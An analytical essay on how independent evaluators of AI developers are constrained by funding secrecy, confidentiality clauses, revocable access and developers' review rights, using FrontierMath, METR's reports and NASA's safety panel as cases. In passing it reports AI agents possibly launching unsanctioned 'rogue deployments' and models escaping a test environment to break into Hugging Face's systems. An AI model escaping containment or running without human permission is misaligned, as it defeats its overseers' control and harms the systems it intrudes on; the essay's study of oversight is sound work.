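Epoch AI now publishes a list of its clients, but a contract once stopped it from naming one. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark, or standard test, of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for AI models. Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

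More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. One of Epoch's contractors wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that the mathematicians had to sign nondisclosure agreements and that Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them in common online writing tools. OpenAI, meanwhile, owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

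Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. At the time, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, without explaining who owned the problems or who could see them.

Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, and had not named the company. The contractor believed that even some of the paper's named authors did not know about OpenAI's role, and that most people expected the questions and answers to stay entirely private. Some contributors might have refused to help if they had known that a developer would get the problems.

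After the contractor's post, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. According to Epoch AI's own account, however, it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The two accounts are largely consistent if the contract protected OpenAI's identity but not the fact that a company was paying, in which case Epoch told its contributors less than the contract allowed.

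OpenAI's access also made the 25% score harder to interpret. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems, but commenters on the post wanted the promise in writing. They also pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. None of them showed that OpenAI had done either.

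Epoch's safeguard was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that can solve 25% of such problems should get about 12 or 13 right, while one that can solve 2% should get about one. A set this small can expose a greatly inflated score, but it can't distinguish 25% from 20%. Epoch had not finished the set when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the result but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

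Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish this information for future benchmarks. It also began contacting the FrontierMath contributors individually. These changes did not affect who owned the original problems, which Epoch still could not share with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

OpenAI may have had a commercial reason for the secrecy. If Epoch had named OpenAI in November, rivals might have guessed that a model with strong mathematical abilities was coming. But Epoch could have kept that secret and still told everyone that an unnamed AI company had paid for the problems and could see most of them.

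### Clauses that protect the reviewer

Some newer contracts let evaluators explain the conditions they worked under. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed information. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, were also allowed to describe the scope and terms of their investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could redact other nonpublic information but not that agreed description.

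In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR offered companies a "silent exit option". If that let a company leave without METR mentioning it, readers cannot tell whether any companies besides the four in the report started the pilot. The option may have persuaded hesitant companies to join. METR could keep most of that benefit by publishing how many companies left without naming them.

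An end date on confidentiality would prevent what happened to Epoch, which could not name its funder until OpenAI gave permission. If the contract sets the date in advance, the evaluator doesn't need permission, and the developer can't delay disclosure until a convenient product launch.

A whistleblower exception lets individual evaluators report certain concerns despite a confidentiality agreement. American law already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law, so Charnock and colleagues would protect reports to the authorities about serious safety risks as well as wrongdoing. They would forbid retaliation by the developer and by the evaluator's employer, which might want to preserve its relationship with the developer. They acknowledge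 that such exceptions could increase developers' liability and that the limits are hard to define. Restricting the exception to confidential reports would ease the concern about liability, because the developer's secrets would not become public.

Courts and legislatures can also order an evaluator to hand over information, and a private contract generally does not excuse it from complying. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator notify the developer where the law allows and seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. A deadline for the developer to respond is important because an unlimited right to review every document first could delay an inquiry for months. Ten working days would usually give the developer time to ask a judge for protection.

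Evaluators also need legal protection when they test a safeguard by trying to break it, because this can look like hacking. A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing within an agreed scope. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends that organizations make similar promises to people who look for flaws in their software.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes a legal safe harbor for researchers and a technical one that would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical protection matters most to researchers who have no contract with the developer and rely on ordinary accounts. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law covers software security testing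 but needs to explicitly cover other AI risks, such as bias and harmful output. A researcher who tests a chatbot for discrimination may therefore have less legal protection than one who tests its servers for security flaws.

Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators this protection only if they follow agreed methods and stay within scope. That is fair, but evaluators can't always tell in advance where the scope ends. An evaluator tracing an AI agent's actions might follow them into a system the contract doesn't mention. A good safe harbor would require the evaluator to stop and ask once they notice this, and would protect what they had done in good faith until then.

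### A bad clause and a good one

A bad confidentiality clause might read:

> The evaluator will not disclose anything it learns through this work, or the fact that the work exists, without the developer's written consent. This duty has no end date.

A better one might read:

> The evaluator will keep secret the kinds of information listed in the appendix, such as unfixed security flaws and trade secrets, each for the period stated there. It may tell anyone it invites to contribute who is paying for the work and who will have access to it. It may publish those facts, along with the purpose, dates and terms of the work, when it first publishes any result or 90 days after the work begins, whichever comes first. Nothing in this clause prevents it from obeying a court order or reporting a serious danger to the authorities in confidence.

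Both clauses protect genuine trade secrets, but the bad one would also let the developer allow publication of a favorable result and block an unfavorable one without breaking the contract. The clause doesn't need to mention unfavorable findings because "everything" includes them.

Under the better clause, Epoch could have told mathematicians about OpenAI's role before they wrote any problems, and told the public when it announced the benchmark, while still keeping the problems secret.

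Negotiators would probably argue most about the appendix, since a cautious developer would want to list almost everything. But the developer would have to settle the list before the evaluator found anything, so it could not tailor the list to hide a particular result.

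## Securing access that does not depend on favorable findings

A good confidentiality clause lets an evaluator discuss work it has already done, but doesn't entitle it to examine the developer's next model. The developer usually decides whether to grant that access, even when the evaluator's funding comes from elsewhere. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but none of its donors can give it access to an unreleased model.

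An evaluator can therefore have a reason to soften its current report even if the developer doesn't pay it. The Panel has much less reason to do so because it exists by statute, although it can still have trouble getting information.

### What one harsh report can cost

The pressure is strongest when an evaluator expects to work with the same developer many times. METR, for example, published at least seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and systems between late October 2025 and early November 2026.

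Suppose a developer invites an evaluator back 90% of the time after a mild report and 60% of the time after a harsh one. If the evaluator is invited back and writes only mild reports from then on, it has a 10% chance of losing the work after each report, so it can expect ten more engagements on average. A mild report today therefore leads to an average of nine future engagements (90% of ten) and a harsh one to six, a difference of three.

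Suppose also that the evaluator values each engagement as much as a $100,000 donation, because it enables research and could make a model safer. The harsh report then costs the evaluator the equivalent of $300,000. It would still publish a finding it thought was worth $1 million for the public to know, but it might tone down one worth $200,000.

Even under this pressure, an evaluator would probably report a model about to cause a disaster. It would be more tempted to soften findings of moderate importance, such as a safeguard that sometimes fails or a company test that proves less than the company claims. Those findings matter because several moderate weaknesses can combine into a serious one.

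Better access strengthens the temptation to soften findings. If the developer offers desks in its offices and a view of its internal systems, each engagement might be worth $500,000 to the evaluator. If the chances of being invited back stayed the same, a harsh report would cost the evaluator $1.5 million, and it might also soften the $1 million finding. To prevent this, a developer that deepens access would also have to make it harder to withdraw.

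| Arrangement | Value of each engagement | Drop in the chance of an invitation after a harsh report | Cost of one harsh report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | $100,000 | From 90% to 60% | $300,000 |
| Deep access that the developer can easily end | $500,000 | From 90% to 60% | $1.5 million |
| Deep access that is hard to end | $500,000 | From 90% to 85% | $250,000 |
| Deep access whatever the report says | $500,000 | None | Nothing |

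These numbers are invented, and few evaluators would make such a calculation consciously. The example also leaves out other audiences. The harsh report might make other developers warier of the evaluator, which would hurt the evaluator further. It might also lead donors and the public to trust the evaluator more, which would reduce the harm. METR has kept its access to Anthropic after publishing criticism, so the real drop may be small, at least for a prominent evaluator.

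### What the Panel can demand

The Panel can expect to review NASA again after a critical report, despite the Administrator's power over its members, budget and charter. But it cannot be sure it will get the information it needs, because the statute gives it no power to issue subpoenas or punish officials who withhold documents. Members have to ask NASA for information, and if a contractor holds it, they depend on the contractor's cooperation or on NASA's rights under the contract.

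This caused a public dispute over the Commercial Crew Program, through which NASA hires companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. In its annual report for 2014, the Panel complained that the program had not been open with it. The Panel said it lacked the information it needed to give an informed opinion on whether the program was safe enough.

NASA had a legitimate reason for some of the secrecy, because it spent much of that year choosing between competing companies. The Panel found that communication improved the following year. Its complaint may have helped, but the competition had also ended by then.

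The Panel accused a named program of withholding information and still returned to that program for its next review. An evaluator that made the same accusation against a developer might not get another review. The Panel's access is therefore more secure, though an evaluator with a good contract may be able to see more.

### METR's account of its own incentives

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, contains the best direct evidence that evaluators feel this pressure. From February 16 to March 16, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such a deployment very hard to stop.

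METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and some smaller judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting the companies' redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

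The second of these choices is easy to defend, because a careful editor might cut weak and marginal claims about anyone. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss. Readers might reasonably want to know which of the four companies supervised its agents best, and a company that came last would have a strong reason to improve, but also a reason not to take part again.

The clearest concession to the companies was that each could leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information in the report. METR got this approval only after preparing a private report for each company, so a company could learn what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

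This gave each company some leverage over METR for most of the exercise. If METR had pressed too hard over a redaction, the company could have withdrawn, and METR would have lost that company's evidence after weeks of work. The leverage shrank once the company gave its approval, because no company had the right to block the public report. METR called that an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

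METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing it disclosed suggests they are wrong. Its candor is a reason to trust it more than an evaluator that has the same relationships and doesn't mention them. But readers cannot tell how much the omissions changed the overall picture, and METR can hardly publish a list of what it left out. It could show the list in confidence to someone with no stake in the companies, who would say publicly whether the omissions mattered.

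A reader who commented on METR's post about the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably right in early 2026, but it became less true in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then had good reason to want investigators the public would believe. METR tentatively planned to repeat the risk assessment in late 2026, and it may now be able to drop the silent exit without losing the companies' participation.

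### From short tests to desks in the office

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely, sending questions through an interface and reading the answers, and they often had little time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models, down from several months in the past. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient.

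The problem went beyond one company. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous and their results less certain. They add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice.

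In 2026 developers began to host embedded assessments, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Some assessments described this way give evaluators much less access than employees have.

| When | Who went where | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One METR employee at Anthropic | Three weeks | Covered only some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents |
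| July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Six days | Covered only the Hugging Face incident |
| Published in October 2026 | One METR and one Redwood employee, testing OpenAI's systems | Three weeks | Covered only the monitoring of OpenAI's own agents |
| From October 2026 | Six METR employees at Anthropic | Ongoing | Continues only while Anthropic agrees |
| Announced in November 2026 | Six Apollo Research employees at OpenAI | Four months | Limits on which OpenAI staff they can freely talk to |
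| From December 2026 | Transluce staff at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI decides on every request for more access |

The March assessment took about three person-weeks. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, their assessment will take about 100. That is a large increase in eight months, but more time does not help with questions outside the agreed scope.

The investigation at OpenAI in the summer shows how much a short visit can miss. OpenAI and the evaluators had planned two days on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that the evaluators could clarify questions and address weaknesses in earlier versions of their report. Even then, the evaluators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often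 unreliable.

OpenAI's flexibility is encouraging, since it could have held the evaluators to two days. But the evaluators depended on that flexibility during an investigation that could embarrass OpenAI, when they should have felt completely free to annoy the company.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host an outside review team with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. On September 12, Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea, as Charnock and colleagues note, but that commits their companies to very little.

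Anthropic started giving METR's team this access within about a month. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That promise, as Anthropic describes it, is weaker than Amodei's, because a company could work with an auditor without giving it a desk or a login.

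OpenAI's first agreements, announced on November 16, fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

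OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. An OpenAI staff member also stressed that the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

A narrow first pilot is reasonable, especially when outsiders will see unreleased models. The approval rule is harder to justify. An employee worried about a safety problem may not want the company to know, and may be someone the company did not think to put on its list. Slack also matters, because evaluators can use it to learn about problems they would not have known to ask about.

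Mowshowitz welcomed the program but wrote that OpenAI appeared to be walking back Altman's promise. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House accord, which he found plausible, but it did not mention the stronger pledge. The two announcements were only nine weeks apart. OpenAI may yet expand the access, as it says it will, but the episode supports critics who argue that a company can withdraw or weaken a voluntary pledge whenever it becomes inconvenient.

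Competition could make developers more likely to withdraw access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that hosts evaluators accepts legal and reputational risks that a rival without them avoids. If the evaluators published damaging findings just as the rival released a new model, the developer's executives might regret having volunteered access.

### Does closeness help or hurt?

Embedding can also weaken a reviewer's independence more slowly, through the familiarity that rotation is meant to limit. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices also have more to lose if the developer asks them to leave.

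Embedding evaluators also makes it harder for the developer to control what evidence they see. Remote evaluators and short-term visitors mostly see what the developer sends or prepares for them, while a team that stays for months can compare the official description of a safeguard with how staff use it. During the summer investigation at OpenAI, the evaluators questioned how OpenAI had built the data sets it gave them and asked for a fuller set of transcripts, which a team with its own access to the records would not have needed to request.

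Employees may also behave differently when evaluators are around, perhaps by choosing their words more carefully or moving a delicate discussion to a channel the evaluators cannot see. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk. It probably fades as people get used to the evaluators, which is an advantage of a long stay. But longer stays also give friendships time to form.

Deep access seems worth the risk that evaluators become too friendly with the developer. A friendly evaluator may understate a problem, but even a stern one cannot report a problem without seeing the evidence. The evaluator's colleagues outside the developer can also check for excessive friendliness, but they can do little about evidence that nobody on the team was allowed to see.

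Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests also help when reviewers have grown familiar with the program they review, because a second team that ran the same test could notice if the first had been too generous.

### The comparison with resident inspectors

Bak-Coleman observes that the idea of embedded evaluators is borrowed from nuclear safety, where government inspectors work permanently at power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Bank examiners are continuously present at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. A meat plant may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there.

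Inspectors at nuclear plants have working conditions similar to those Amodei promised. Federal rules require the plants to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. A nuclear plant that shut its inspectors out would be breaking the law and could lose its license, and a meat plant without an inspector would have to stop slaughtering. A developer, however, could end an embedded assessment and keep training and selling models. The government also assigns the nuclear inspectors, as it does bank examiners, so their next job does not depend on the plant.

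Even official inspectors do not always have unlimited access. Charnock and colleagues note that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, may visit only agreed points within declared sites, and that a country must consent to each inspector. OpenAI's approval of individual Transluce staff therefore has a precedent in official inspections. Unlike OpenAI, however, a country bound by a safeguards agreement cannot simply let the inspections lapse after an unfavorable report.

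A developer could voluntarily imitate the meat plant by promising not to release a major model while it had no embedded evaluator. This would discourage it from dropping an evaluator, but would also let evaluators delay a release by resigning. A grace period of perhaps 60 days to find a replacement would limit that power. Few developers would accept even this version without legal pressure, but accepting it would be stronger evidence of a developer's intentions than pledging desks and laptops.

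### Terms that would protect access

Until the law requires access, evaluators have to rely on their contracts. Charnock and colleagues recommend that both sides agree on access rights, and on a way to request more, before an assessment begins. This stops a developer from restricting access once the evaluator finds something interesting. The agreed list can't cover every surprise, so the rules for additional requests may matter more than the list.

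They also recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers where that is more appropriate. This is easier to check than a promise of "sufficient" access, because evaluators can compare their permissions with those of a particular internal team. But a developer that withheld information from its own safety team could meet this standard and still show evaluators little. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets a higher standard, access equal to that of highly privileged employees. It also covers private conversations with relevant staff, which would rule out the approval list that applies to Apollo.

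Charnock and colleagues would require a developer that refuses a request to give the evaluator a specific reason. The reason should be in writing, so that the developer cannot change it later. If the developer does not answer within five working days, the evaluator should be free to count the request as refused. In a six-week pilot such as Transluce's, a three-week wait for an answer uses up half the available time, even if the request is granted.

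Written reasons for refusing access will do little to restrain a developer if nobody outside sees them. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives it the right to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, and Transluce will do so. OpenAI can still refuse a request, but it knows that readers will learn of the refusal. Every evaluator should ask for the same term, which disadvantages a developer only if it refuses reasonable requests.

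The weakness of this safeguard is that a developer can refuse only what an evaluator asks for. An evaluator that wants to stay on good terms may avoid requests that it expects to annoy the developer, and it cannot ask for records that it does not know exist. Publishing the number of requests might help with the first problem, since hardly any requests in a long assessment would look odd. The developer could reduce the second by giving evaluators an index of its safety records at the start.

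Developers need to be able to cut off someone's access immediately if they suspect a leak, but they could also use that power to punish unfavorable findings. A contract could let the developer suspend an individual at once but require 90 days' notice and a published reason to end the whole assessment early. The evaluator would keep its access during those 90 days and could finish its report.

A notice requirement protects the current report better than it protects the next assignment, because a developer could still wait for the contract to expire and then choose someone else. A long contract term would make those decisions rarer, and a requirement to explain a nonrenewal would make them more awkward. In the numerical example, these measures might move an evaluator from the second row of the table toward the third, but they would not move it to the last row because the developer would still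 have a choice.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, whose signatories include people from METR and Transluce, says that developers should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. It asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can count on after a harsh report. These protections do not include a right to continued access, although losing access is probably the likeliest form of retaliation, since declining to renew a contract may attract no attention, while suing a small nonprofit makes a developer look like a bully. The Forum should explicitly name loss of access as a form of retaliation.

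The letter's call for several evaluators at each developer would help, because the remaining teams could speak up if one left after a harsh report. But having several evaluators could also make each one easier to replace, so a team may feel less secure than one the developer cannot do without. Giving the teams overlapping terms and different subjects would solve this, because the developer could not quietly hand a critic's work to a more agreeable team.

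The signatories want embedded evaluations to supplement wider access for independent researchers, not replace it. Wider access could also protect evaluators. Researchers who can test a released model without a special invitation have no privileged access to lose, so they can publish harsh findings more freely. They cannot see a developer's internal systems, but if they keep finding problems in released models that the embedded team had called safe, the team will have to explain why it missed them.

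## Publishing when the developer can review the text

A developer that gives an evaluator deep access usually asks to read the report before publication. This is reasonable because an outsider can misread internal data or unknowingly publish a trade secret. But if the developer also has the right to change or block the text, it can undo much of the benefit of the access.

### Four rights over a report

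A developer can hold any of four rights over an evaluator's report, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Right | What the developer may do | What a reader can infer from the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Point out factual errors, which the evaluator decides whether to fix | The conclusions are the evaluator's own, and so is the choice of evidence |
| Redaction | Remove specified kinds of information | The conclusions are probably the evaluator's own, but evidence for or against them may be missing |
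| Approval | Withhold consent until the wording is acceptable | The developer could tolerate every sentence, and the evaluator may have wanted stronger ones |
| Veto | Stop the report from appearing at all | The developer preferred publication to silence, and may have stopped other reports |

A developer with a right of approval can effectively veto a report by withholding approval for long enough. But companies tend to use approval to negotiate the wording and a veto to decide whether the report is published at all. A contract can also limit approval to confidential information, which makes it much like a right to redact.

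A veto can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, six of them favorable, and vetoes three of the four unfavorable ones. The public sees seven reviews, of which six (86%) are favorable. Each of the seven could truthfully carry a note that the developer had a veto and did not use it, but readers would learn little from it because they cannot see the vetoed reports.

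A developer's right to request changes can affect a draft before the developer sees it, even if the developer never uses that right. An evaluator that needs the developer's approval may leave out a sentence it expects the developer to reject, then truthfully report that the developer requested no changes.

### Where METR's reports fall

METR has published under most of these arrangements, and it usually states which one applied.

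METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its August 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions: details and specific language from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

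Sato considered OpenAI's review reasonable because METR did not intend the report as robust formal oversight. That is a fair description of METR's intentions, but OpenAI described METR's evaluation in the safety document for GPT-5, where many readers would take it for an outside check. Evaluators have little control over how people use their work, so they would be safer negotiating every public report as if it would serve as oversight.

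METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, because the four companies had approval rights only over non-public information about themselves. METR notified them by sending a draft one week before the planned publication date, then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies therefore had something like a right to correct the conclusions and redact the evidence, in addition to the silent exit.

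The weakness was that METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. By its own account, a number of interesting details that supported its key claims were removed without a note. Readers can trust that the conclusions are METR's, but an unmarked passage may still be incomplete.

The same month, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which METR thought did not adequately support its conclusion. The original review covered the report as METR first received it, and the updated one covered changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended that people read the original. One of the problems it described was that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one in a survey of its staff. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence,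 including its own tests. Publishing both versions let Anthropic fix its mistakes while keeping a record of them, which is probably the best way to handle corrections.

The clearest example of a veto came in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, METR made minor changes to the wording and methodology but did not change its conclusions.

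METR published two more reviews of Anthropic on November 5. Anthropic had only the right to redact them, but its redactions removed most of the best evidence from one. It used this right far more heavily than the stronger right it had over the October review, most likely because the October review contained few new secrets. That review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, while the November work drew on months of internal data.

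A report's date also doesn't reliably show which terms applied to it. Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR on October 15, and according to the headline of 春夏冬's article, the company has no veto over METR's risk analyses. The review that appeared five days later was still subject to a veto because METR had agreed to it under older terms.

### The assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

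One of the two November publications was METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company between August 12 and October 29, or about 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

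Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. The access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

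The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

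METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI supplied 80% of the increase when Anthropic's pace doubled, so without AI that pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

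A reader with only the public figures could reasonably settle on 1.4 or 2.5. METR settled on about two, partly because of evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help other developers move faster.

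METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table gives readers a rough idea of what is missing, which an ordinary redaction would not. The table is incomplete because METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the secrets they protected. In METR's view, readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

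The redacted evidence may be no more alarming than the published evidence. METR wrote that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was free to make, and he may be right. The missing material on bottlenecks is probably the greatest loss, because it would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue, which matters more for policy than the exact pace in October 2026.

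Anthropic also narrowed the assessment partway through by dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. No redaction could show that the check had been dropped, and the public knows about it only because METR chose to mention it. METR also chose to mention the evaluator in job talks, whose work was reviewed by a colleague without that conflict.

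Anthropic did not use its review rights to hide the main conclusion, although "twice as fast" was awkward for a company that had called on the industry to slow down. The redactions mostly made the conclusion harder for others to check.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

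In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-times speedup, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

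The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold. No one can measure the pace of AI research that precisely, so the private version better supported the conclusion that it was unclear whether the company had met the threshold than the conclusion that it had not yet done so.

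In Anthropic's defense, the public sentence matched its central estimate, which it believed was, if anything, too high. The omission is harder to defend, because learning that Anthropic was unsure about its own threshold would not help a rival train models faster. The omitted sentence became public within about three months anyway, but until then only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference.

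In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Even the heavily redacted assessment was useful to outsiders. One day after publication, Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

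### The Panel's annual report

The Panel's statute requires the Panel to report every year to the Administrator and to Congress, and gives NASA no right to approve, edit or delay the report. NASA provides the Panel's staff and pays for its technical writing, so some NASA employees almost certainly see drafts. The statute does not specify whether the agency's managers may read a draft to check the facts. If managers do, the Panel's members decide which corrections to accept. An Administrator who ordered the members to change a finding would conflict with the Federal Advisory Committee Act's provisions against inappropriate influence.

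The public also has ways to detect interference. The Panel discusses its concerns in public meetings during the year, so a reader can compare the minutes with the annual report and ask why any concern is missing. The same act lets the public inspect a committee's drafts, with some exemptions, but nobody has a similar right to see METR's drafts.

METR is better than the Panel at explaining what it leaves out. The Panel also has to keep some secrets out of print, but it does not normally state in its annual reports what it left out and whether that mattered. It could easily add such a statement, though its absence does less harm than it would in an AI report, because Congress can demand the underlying documents from NASA.

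### Commercial secrets and open evidence

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the November redactions. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The concern about speed has merit, because people who think AI is advancing too quickly should not want the methods for accelerating it to spread. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided the borderline cases.

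Cotra (2026) made the best argument for openness six weeks before the assessment, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to expect evaluators to "verify" that a company is safe, because scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control and companies' claims on the subject are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but could make the difficult judgments themselves.

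Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could help set standards. Readers could tell careful evaluators from careless ones, so a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

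However, Anthropic fears copying. If one company learns from a report how another monitors its AI agents, both become safer, but learning how another trains models faster speeds up the race. The case for openness is therefore strongest for evidence about safeguards and weakest for evidence about the pace of research, because it is hard to show how fast a company is improving without hinting at how. Cotra accepts some redactions to protect intellectual property, and her team's report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts and code.

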